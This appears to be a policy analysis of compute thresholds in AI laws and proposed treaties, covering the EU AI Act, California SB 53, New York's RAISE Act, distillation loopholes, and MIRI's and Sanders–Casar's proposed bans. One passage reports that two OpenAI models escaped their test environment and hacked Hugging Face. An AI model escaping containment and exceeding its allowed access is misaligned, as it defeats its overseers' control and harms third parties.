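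The United States has no federal threshold in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including its safety test results and how they protected its parameters. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An export rule from Biden's last days in office would have required a licence to export the parameters of some models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but the Commerce Department dropped it that May.

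Several states have acted instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Most of the law's duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*.

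New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, as a guideline | Documentation, summary of training data | In force |
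| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US export rule on model parameters | 10^26 | Export licences | Dropped May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Public reports, incident reports; more for large developers | In force |
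| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as California | From January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Risk assessment and risk management | In force since January 2026 |

Congress is also considering a draft bill written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two more proposals, a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which members of Congress outlined in November.

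### How lawmakers chose the numbers

The EU's reasoning is the best documented. In December 2023, just after negotiators had agreed on the Act, the Commission said on a question-and-answer page that 10^25 FLOP captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It said these models could pose systemic risks because nobody yet understood their capabilities well enough. GPT-4 had taken about twice that much compute to train, so the threshold was a little below the largest model then in wide use. In the Act's preamble, compute is only one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities, and the threshold is expected to change as the technology does.

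The American threshold was instead set a little above existing models, at about five times GPT-4's compute. The computer scientist Sara Hooker pointed out in 2024 that no deployed model had reached it. The executive order gives no reason for the number, which was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. Three months before the order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) had suggested 10^26 FLOP as a possible cutoff. Its co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the idea was known in the industry, but the order cites no source.

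The order set its threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations, which at least one existing model had already exceeded. Epoch AI found in January 2024 that xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model, had been trained with about six times that amount.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models that exceeded the federal threshold of 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A new state office would have set the compute threshold from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

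The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 includes a statement defending the threshold on the grounds that companies above it spend hundreds of millions of dollars training the most advanced models. At the rental price used earlier for an H100, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or half that in 8-bit arithmetic. The threshold therefore largely tests how much a developer can afford, which makes it a sensible way to spare small companies but a weak measure of danger.

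Legislators also made the compute threshold harder to change. According to the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis, they removed models below the threshold from the bill and ended the Attorney General's power to change which developers it covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will send the legislature recommendations every year. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

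The Commission based its lower threshold on the size of small models. The Act's preamble treats a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes an early working paper in which the Commission proposed 10^22 FLOP as the compute equivalent. The final guidelines raised this to 10^23 FLOP. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines list eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

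These are small models trained on very large amounts of text. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, more than 800 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model that size. The Commission's figure therefore reflects how companies were training small models in 2025 and is a poor guide to how much compute general ability requires.

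### What goes into the total

All these laws count the main training run, but they differ on what else they count. SB 53's total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A fair reading would include the compute a model uses to produce its attempts during reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation.

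The EU counts more, because the Act's preamble includes compute used for any activity meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Under the 2025 guidelines, a developer can leave out compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, as well as compute for work that doesn't contribute to the model's abilities, such as safety testing. Developers have to estimate the total before a large pretraining run begins, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%, a much smaller error than outsiders can achieve when they estimate totals from test scores.

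None of the laws adjusts for the precision of the arithmetic. Precision doesn't change the number of operations needed to train a given model on a given text, but it changes how long they take. A regulator who knows only how many chips a developer used, and for how long, could therefore misjudge the number of operations by a factor of two.

Compute inherited from someone else's model is harder to deal with. If the EU ignored it, a company could train a very large model a little further and have no obligations, but counting all of it might impose every duty of a frontier developer on a student who fine-tuned the same model on a laptop. As a compromise, the Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its *General FAQ* describes this threshold as deliberately high, so that most fine-tuning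 stays below it.

By OpenAI's own figures, fine-tuning GPT-3 into InstructGPT added less than 2% to the original model's compute, far below the one-third line. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM added about 36% to Llama 2's, which would put it just over the line if Epoch AI's rounded figures are right. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

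California includes the original model's compute when deciding whether a modified model is a frontier model. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. SB 1047 would have set a separate threshold for modified models, at 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

### A model trained from scratch and its distilled equivalent

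Distillation can put two equally capable models on opposite sides of a threshold. Suppose that company A trains a model from random initialisation with 10^12 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens of text:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Company B then pays for access to A's model and has it write 5 × 10^12 tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this costs:

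2 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^12) = 10^25 FLOP

B mixes this with ordinary text and trains a student with 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

We assume that the student does as well as A's model on every test regulators care about. This overstates how well distillation works, since a student usually falls a little short of its teacher. Still, a 13-fold saving is in line with how quickly developers have caught up with existing models.

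| What the total includes for B's model | FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Plus generating the text | 1.9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Plus training A's model | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

In California, A's model is a frontier model and B's isn't. In the EU, B's model is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 only because its total includes the compute used to generate the text. If A or anyone else had put the same text online for free, B could leave out that compute, and the total would be below the threshold. No current law adds the compute used to train the teacher.

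The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million. B's training run would have cost roughly $12.5 million at the same rental price, so that version would have covered it. But the final version uses California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and that definition has no such clause.

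Removing that clause weakens the law, but the clause had problems too. B's duties would have depended on whether A's model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, which A might not have disclosed. Text from earlier models is also now so common in training data that regulators could struggle to tell which models are distilled.

### Compute as a first filter

The fullest defence of these thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance. They argue that regulators need a simple way to pick out the few models worth a closer look, and that compute does this better than any other single number, though they don't claim it measures risk. Compute correlates with capability. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and outsiders can check the figure against the number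 of chips and the length of the run. A compute threshold also exempts nearly all small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler would use evaluations to decide what precautions a model above the threshold needs.

Hooker disagrees in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B within a year, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, about a fifth as much.

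She adds that developers can improve a finished model without much further training, for instance by letting it use tools or reason for longer before it answers. The training total includes none of that work. She also sees no evidence that risk jumps at 10^25 or 10^26, and thinks the thresholds wrongly assume that researchers can predict what emerges at each scale.

An example from biology partly supports her argument. Evo 2, a DNA model published in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, twenty times the executive order's threshold for biological models. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. That choice surely matters more for safety than the amount of compute, but a compute threshold can't account for it.

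Heim and Koessler anticipate much of this in their proposal. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and that regulators will have to update the thresholds and add other measures. A filter can also flag many harmless models without doing much damage, since an evaluation can clear them afterwards, but missing a dangerous model is a serious failure. Heim has argued elsewhere, with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown, that the developers with the most compute will usually discover a dangerous ability first, which would give governments some time to prepare before smaller developers could reproduce it.

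This defence depends on the threshold staying below the most capable models, and 10^26 may no longer be low enough. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its frontier models were trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. In a comment, Vladimir Nesov notes that the disclosure covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and guesses that the largest ones used more.

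So some of the most capable models in the world may not be frontier models under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models is above the threshold, but many of the law's duties apply only to frontier models. The EU's lower threshold is less likely to miss capable models, though it has missed some too. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, was well below it. So was R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from V3, which came close to the performance of OpenAI's best released model in January 2025.

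Hooker seems right that nobody has justified the particular numbers, and Heim and Koessler are right that a first filter doesn't need an exact number. But the filter does need to catch frontier models, and the 10^26 threshold now appears to miss several.

Covering a model with a compute threshold also does little good if the duties that follow are too narrow. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. A lower compute threshold would not have fixed that gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then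 asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

### How many models the thresholds will capture

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because compute gets cheaper and budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much compute developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes in roughly past proportions. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (both ranges are 90% confidence intervals). They also expect each year to add more models than the one before.

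Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, with about two new ones a month during 2024. At that rate, the total would be around 65 in December 2026 and 115 at the end of 2028, so the lower end of the forecast requires almost no acceleration. The number today is uncertain because leading developers have largely stopped publishing their training compute.

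The forecast for 10^26 looks less reliable. Epoch AI's published estimates put only a few models above that threshold, including Grok 3, Grok 4 and, by one of its two estimates, GPT-4.5. Others have certainly passed it since. But if Anthropic can train most of its frontier models with less compute, the number of models above 10^26 may grow more slowly than Kumar and Manning assumed.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover too many companies. He told an audience in November that it is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he had warned that the Anthropic draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

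He has a point about the trend. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million to $14 million, which many start-ups can already afford. But his factor of 100 applies to the largest runs. Many of Anthropic's models are at most ten times the threshold he objects to, so one high enough to satisfy him would probably exclude them.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

One way to keep the number of new models covered each year from growing is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Hooker also favours a moving threshold, such as a percentile of the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk.

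A threshold that moves with the largest training run also has drawbacks. Someone has to know how much compute that run used, which its developer may keep secret. If it used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, which would exclude the same Claude models that California's threshold does. The threshold would also rise as larger models appeared, freeing developers from their duties for older models that were as dangerous as before. A given level of ability takes less compute every year, so a threshold meant to track danger should move down instead.

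Other proposals base the threshold on the developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach and suggested a trigger such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from how a company behaves, including how it uses models it never releases, and a company can't escape such a rule by keeping each training run just under a compute limit.

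According to Alston & Bird, New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. An amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue, as described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is an odd measure of a laboratory's capacity. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 but had no revenue, so it would have been exempt from California's strictest duties however large its models were.

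*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto, was sceptical of thresholds based only on the developer. It judged compute the best of the measures based on cost, but recommended combining it with others for most purposes. SB 53 partly does this, because its strictest duties apply only when a model exceeds the compute threshold and its developer exceeds the revenue threshold. But requiring both narrows the law, and a law meant to catch unexpected dangers would do better to apply when either threshold is exceeded.

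The most direct alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. The EU formally does this already, since its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and exceeding the compute figure only creates a presumption that it does. The first version of SB 1047 similarly covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Under such a test, a distilled model is treated the same as the teacher it matches.

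But nobody can test a model before it exists, and the July incidents happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. Tests can also miss abilities that appear only when users give a model better tools or more time. Pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI proposed for voluntary limits, is available earlier. Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but not how much reinforcement learning will add.

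California may soon rely less on thresholds of any kind. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes November 2026 proposals that include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that he will work on them with the legislature from January, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the standards cover every developer, the state will need another way to decide which to inspect first, and compute is still one of the few things it could check before a model is finished.

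## Proposed international caps on training compute

Current laws that use compute thresholds let developers train models of any size, as long as they meet the duties that apply above the threshold. A compute cap would forbid the largest training runs. Two draft treaties, from 2023 and 2025, set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs of late 2026.

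The 2025 draft is much more detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to progress in general-purpose AI that might last for decades. Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, want to prevent superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think nobody knows how to make such a system safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join.

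### What the draft would allow

The draft sets three thresholds, which MIRI's *Summary* repeated unchanged in May 2026. The last column shows where some familiar models would have fallen.

| Training run | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | GPT-2 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | AlphaStar, GPT-3 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, Grok 4 |
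| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned | ALLaM |

At the rental price used earlier, 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 and 10^24 about $1.4 million.

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed the cap by mid-2025, before the draft appeared, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using these models. Models whose parameters are already public can't be recalled, so the draft limits how much further training anyone can give them. The further training that turned Llama 2 into ALLaM took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times what the draft would permit.

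A developer who wanted to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over the code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Testing models of this size would also show the body whether methods were still improving despite the agreement.

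The draft counts operations more strictly than existing laws do. It includes large searches for the best training settings, which the usual training compute figures leave out. It also uses the higher of the actual number of operations and the equivalent number in 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer couldn't shrink the total by changing the precision. But its definition of a training run covers only computation that adjusts a model's parameters. The compute an older, larger model uses to write training text would apparently not count, so developers could use distillation to lower their total. The technical body could close this gap for runs above 10^22 FLOP by leaving distillation off the list of approved techniques.

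Some projects could get exemptions. The technical body could let developers of medical systems or self-driving cars exceed the cap under supervision.

### Why the numbers are so low

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the draft came out, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see it, so it makes sense to brake early. Setting the cap too low would mean losing some useful models, but Scher and colleagues think setting it too high could be fatal and impossible to correct.

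This is a good argument for a low cap, but it would support 10^23 FLOP as well as 10^24. The authors chose the figures by looking at existing models. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed harmless, and a run of that size is too large for a hobbyist to do by accident. They set the cap slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. They expected models at that level to be safe with the methods of the time, and wanted a margin in case methods improved.

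Much of that margin may already be gone. The paper accepts the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching DeepSeek-V3 in December 2026 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and matching GPT-4 would take about 3 × 10^23. Both figures are below the cap, so a developer could train such a model with the inspectors' approval. The paper predicts that by the time an agreement took effect, models trained at the cap would be more capable than those of 2025, perhaps much more.

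Proposals for caps cite earlier treaties with numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships and forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of them. In both cases rivals accepted limits below what they already had, though a cap at a thousandth of the largest training run would be a far deeper cut.

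The authors justify their thresholds by the compute used for existing models, not by estimates of the brain's computation. The cap equals Cotra's figure for the computation in one human upbringing, and Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like system is only twice the monitoring threshold, but both matches seem to be coincidences. The authors bring up human learning only when they discuss research. People learn from much less data than current models do, which the authors take as a sign that much more efficient algorithms remain to be found. They also list brain-inspired AI among the approaches that the agreement might have to restrict later.

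### Finding the chips

A training run is hard to detect from outside, but chips are physical objects that can be located. The draft would give each country 120 days to find every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Chips would count as a group if they were in the same place, worked together on one job or had a connection between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is beyond a home internet connection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a group of that size to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. An earlier version of the draft, which Scher described in his talk, set the threshold at eight.

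Companies could keep their large data centres, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. The technical body would keep a register of the chips and would need 14 days' notice before anyone moved them. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had seen it destroyed.

The limit of 16 chips is meant to fit the training thresholds. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 unmonitored H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the cap of 10^24 FLOP in two years. The chip limit would therefore make it slow to break the cap but would do little to enforce the monitoring threshold. The authors accept this because they think training on such a small scale is probably safe.

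Hidden medium-sized clusters are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 H100s would reach the cap in about 12 days. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections to find such clusters.

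New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. Scher guesses that about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. Taiwan's disputed status complicates any treaty, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under a special arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and one proposal is to do the same for chips. China's own chip industry is growing, which could make the supply chain harder to monitor.

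Inspectors would then have to check what the chips in declared facilities were doing. The chips' owners could run existing models but not train large new ones. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange much more data during training than when they run a finished model, so slow network cables could prevent training but still let owners run models. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Chips might eventually have a built-in system that reports their use, but making it secure against a government would take an estimated two to five years. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

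Reinforcement learning makes this check harder because a model producing attempts at a task during training may look to an inspector like a finished model in ordinary use.

### Restricting research

A cap on compute alone would get weaker each year. At the threefold rate, the cluster size above which inspectors need to watch would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if governments could.

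Progress can also come in jumps. The paper uses an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. It also predicts that approaches other than deep learning would take far less compute, in which case the cap would not hold.

The draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. The technical body would decide which of this work to allow under monitoring and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

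To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside companies. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The authors admit that a project on a new approach might need only a few people and commonly available hardware. Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's big uncertainties.

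### Changing the thresholds

If research continued anyway, the thresholds would have to come down. The head of the technical body could change them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and each would have a veto.

This lets the body react quickly to a breakthrough, but either country could stop a lower cap from becoming permanent. The system protects members from a cap that falls without their consent, at the risk of leaving it too high. That risk fits poorly with the authors' view that setting the cap too high is by far the worse mistake.

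### Other proposals

The draft treaty of 2023 would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Developers who use 10^21 FLOP or more would have to show that they followed safety rules. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took nearly twice that much, so this lower threshold would cover many small projects. The draft describes both figures as imperfect measures of ability and states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Countries would meet at least once a year to review the cap. The draft does not derive either number from the brain or from anything else.

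Both drafts set the same cap, which is odd. If 10^24 FLOP was the right level in 2023, threefold efficiency gains each year would have lowered it to about 10^23 by 2025. This suggests that 10^24 is a convenient round number below the leading models rather than a precise limit.

The two drafts differ most on enforcement. Under the 2023 draft, countries would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate inspection details later, while the 2025 draft specifies how inspectors would find chips and check their use.

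Other proposals don't rely on a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, has suggested limits on pretraining loss. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed risky systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

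The best-known American proposal for a ban defines the systems it would forbid by what they can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill they unveiled in September 2026, gives no compute figure. It counts a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the definition in MIRI's draft.

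The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and stop development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide.

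The bill goes further by banning systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six and that a single one is enough. Nobody could develop, fund, deploy or even possess such a system. The traits include:

- the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research
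- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to deceive people
- the ability to modify its own functions

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors said in their own press release that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The magazine also cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

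The bill's text seems to support that objection. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but if possessing a model with one listed trait is illegal, the most widely used models would probably have to be withdrawn. MIRI's draft is milder in this respect, since it leaves existing models in use.

Like other rules based on a model's abilities, the bill would cover a dangerous model however little compute its developer used, but officials could confirm a violation only after training. With a compute cap, officials could confirm a violation before training finished, but the cap would not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than the limit. The two kinds of rule could work together, with a cap on the size of training runs and a ban on any model that turned out to be dangerous.

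### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt they propose would mean giving up useful abilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end America's lead in AI. They reply that people could keep using current models and that specialised systems could still improve. But the limit on further training would make it hard to keep current models up to date. They also think that even a 10% chance of human extinction, which they describe as a common estimate among experts, would justify these losses. This argument is much less persuasive to someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that a halt would only postpone it.

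The authors argue that governments shouldn't wait until the danger is clearer, as critics of a halt suggest, because a cap on training works only if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Once models can do much of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people run them, which is much harder than monitoring training. In August 2025, the authors thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter. If METR's estimate is right, that assumption no longer holds, and the draft would need stricter rules on running models than they had planned.

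A country might also cheat or refuse to join. Members could respond with export controls and sanctions, and the draft permits narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities as a last resort. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, and the others could use that year to make sure it didn't keep the means to build a superintelligence. A country could also ignore the agreement and start a large training run with the chips it had. Destroying all AI chips would make such a breakout take perhaps a decade or more, but the authors judge that monitoring the chips is enough and preserves more of their benefits.

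The draft would give the United States and China a great deal of power. Their inspectors would decide which models anyone in a member country could train above 10^22 FLOP, and their officials could question researchers. Governments might abuse the records of chips and people. The paper argues that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. But it also says that nobody is on track to make a superintelligence obedient. If so, that danger is unlikely to arise and does little to justify the proposed powers. The paper gives a better answer when it suggests narrow legal authority, shared control and openness about how officials use these powers.

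The hardest problem is getting countries to agree. The authors said in 2025 that the political will didn't exist. Scher points out that the chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, had a market of about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. The real gap is smaller, because the first figure is the size of a market and the second is the value of a company. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI development as a race that the United States was winning.

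A country that stopped alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a problem for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop American development without waiting for a treaty. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is open to a temporary pause, even for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Casar responds to such criticism by saying that no other industry gets to set its own limits according to how much risk it will tolerate. That is a fair argument for regulation, but it doesn't address competition from abroad.

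*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, but says it is unlikely to pass in a Congress controlled by Republicans. In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill against AI that designs and builds better AI, which he thought some Republicans might support. Reason found that the original bill uses the term for this, "recursive self-improvement", once and never defines it, so courts and companies could not tell from the bill exactly what the term means.

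MIRI proposes to reach its agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track its own chips. They would then set up direct lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would sign binding limits and bring in other countries only after testing ways to verify compliance. These steps would make a deal more likely, but they would take time. Scher warns that chips would spread further in the meantime, and that a government expecting inspectors in a year might use that year to build a secret data centre.

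## What thresholds can catch if general learning is cheap

Whether a compute threshold would apply to the first general learner depends on which estimate of its training compute is right. The table compares four estimates with four thresholds and shows whether a run of each size is above or below each threshold, and by what factor.

| Estimate (FLOP) | 10^22 (draft treaty, monitoring) | 10^24 (draft treaty, ban) | 10^25 (EU) | 10^26 (California, New York) |
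|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22, Byrnes's brain-like system | Above, 2 | Below, 50 | Below, 500 | Below, 5,000 |
| 10^24, one human upbringing | Above, 100 | Equal | Below, 10 | Below, 100 |
| 10^27, upbringing with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | Above, 100,000 | Above, 1,000 | Above, 100 | Above, 10 |
| 10^30, brain-sized transformer | Above, 10^8 | Above, 10^6 | Above, 10^5 | Above, 10^4 |

Only the 10^22 threshold is below all four estimates, and no country has adopted it. If Byrnes is right, a developer could train a brain-like system today without having to tell any government. The run would use only a fifth of the compute in the European Commission's 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models.

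The draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP would just cover Byrnes's system if training it takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. But his remark that one gaming chip might be enough implies a total nearer 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Even if the higher figure is right at first, a threefold improvement each year would bring the requirement under the threshold in less than eight months.

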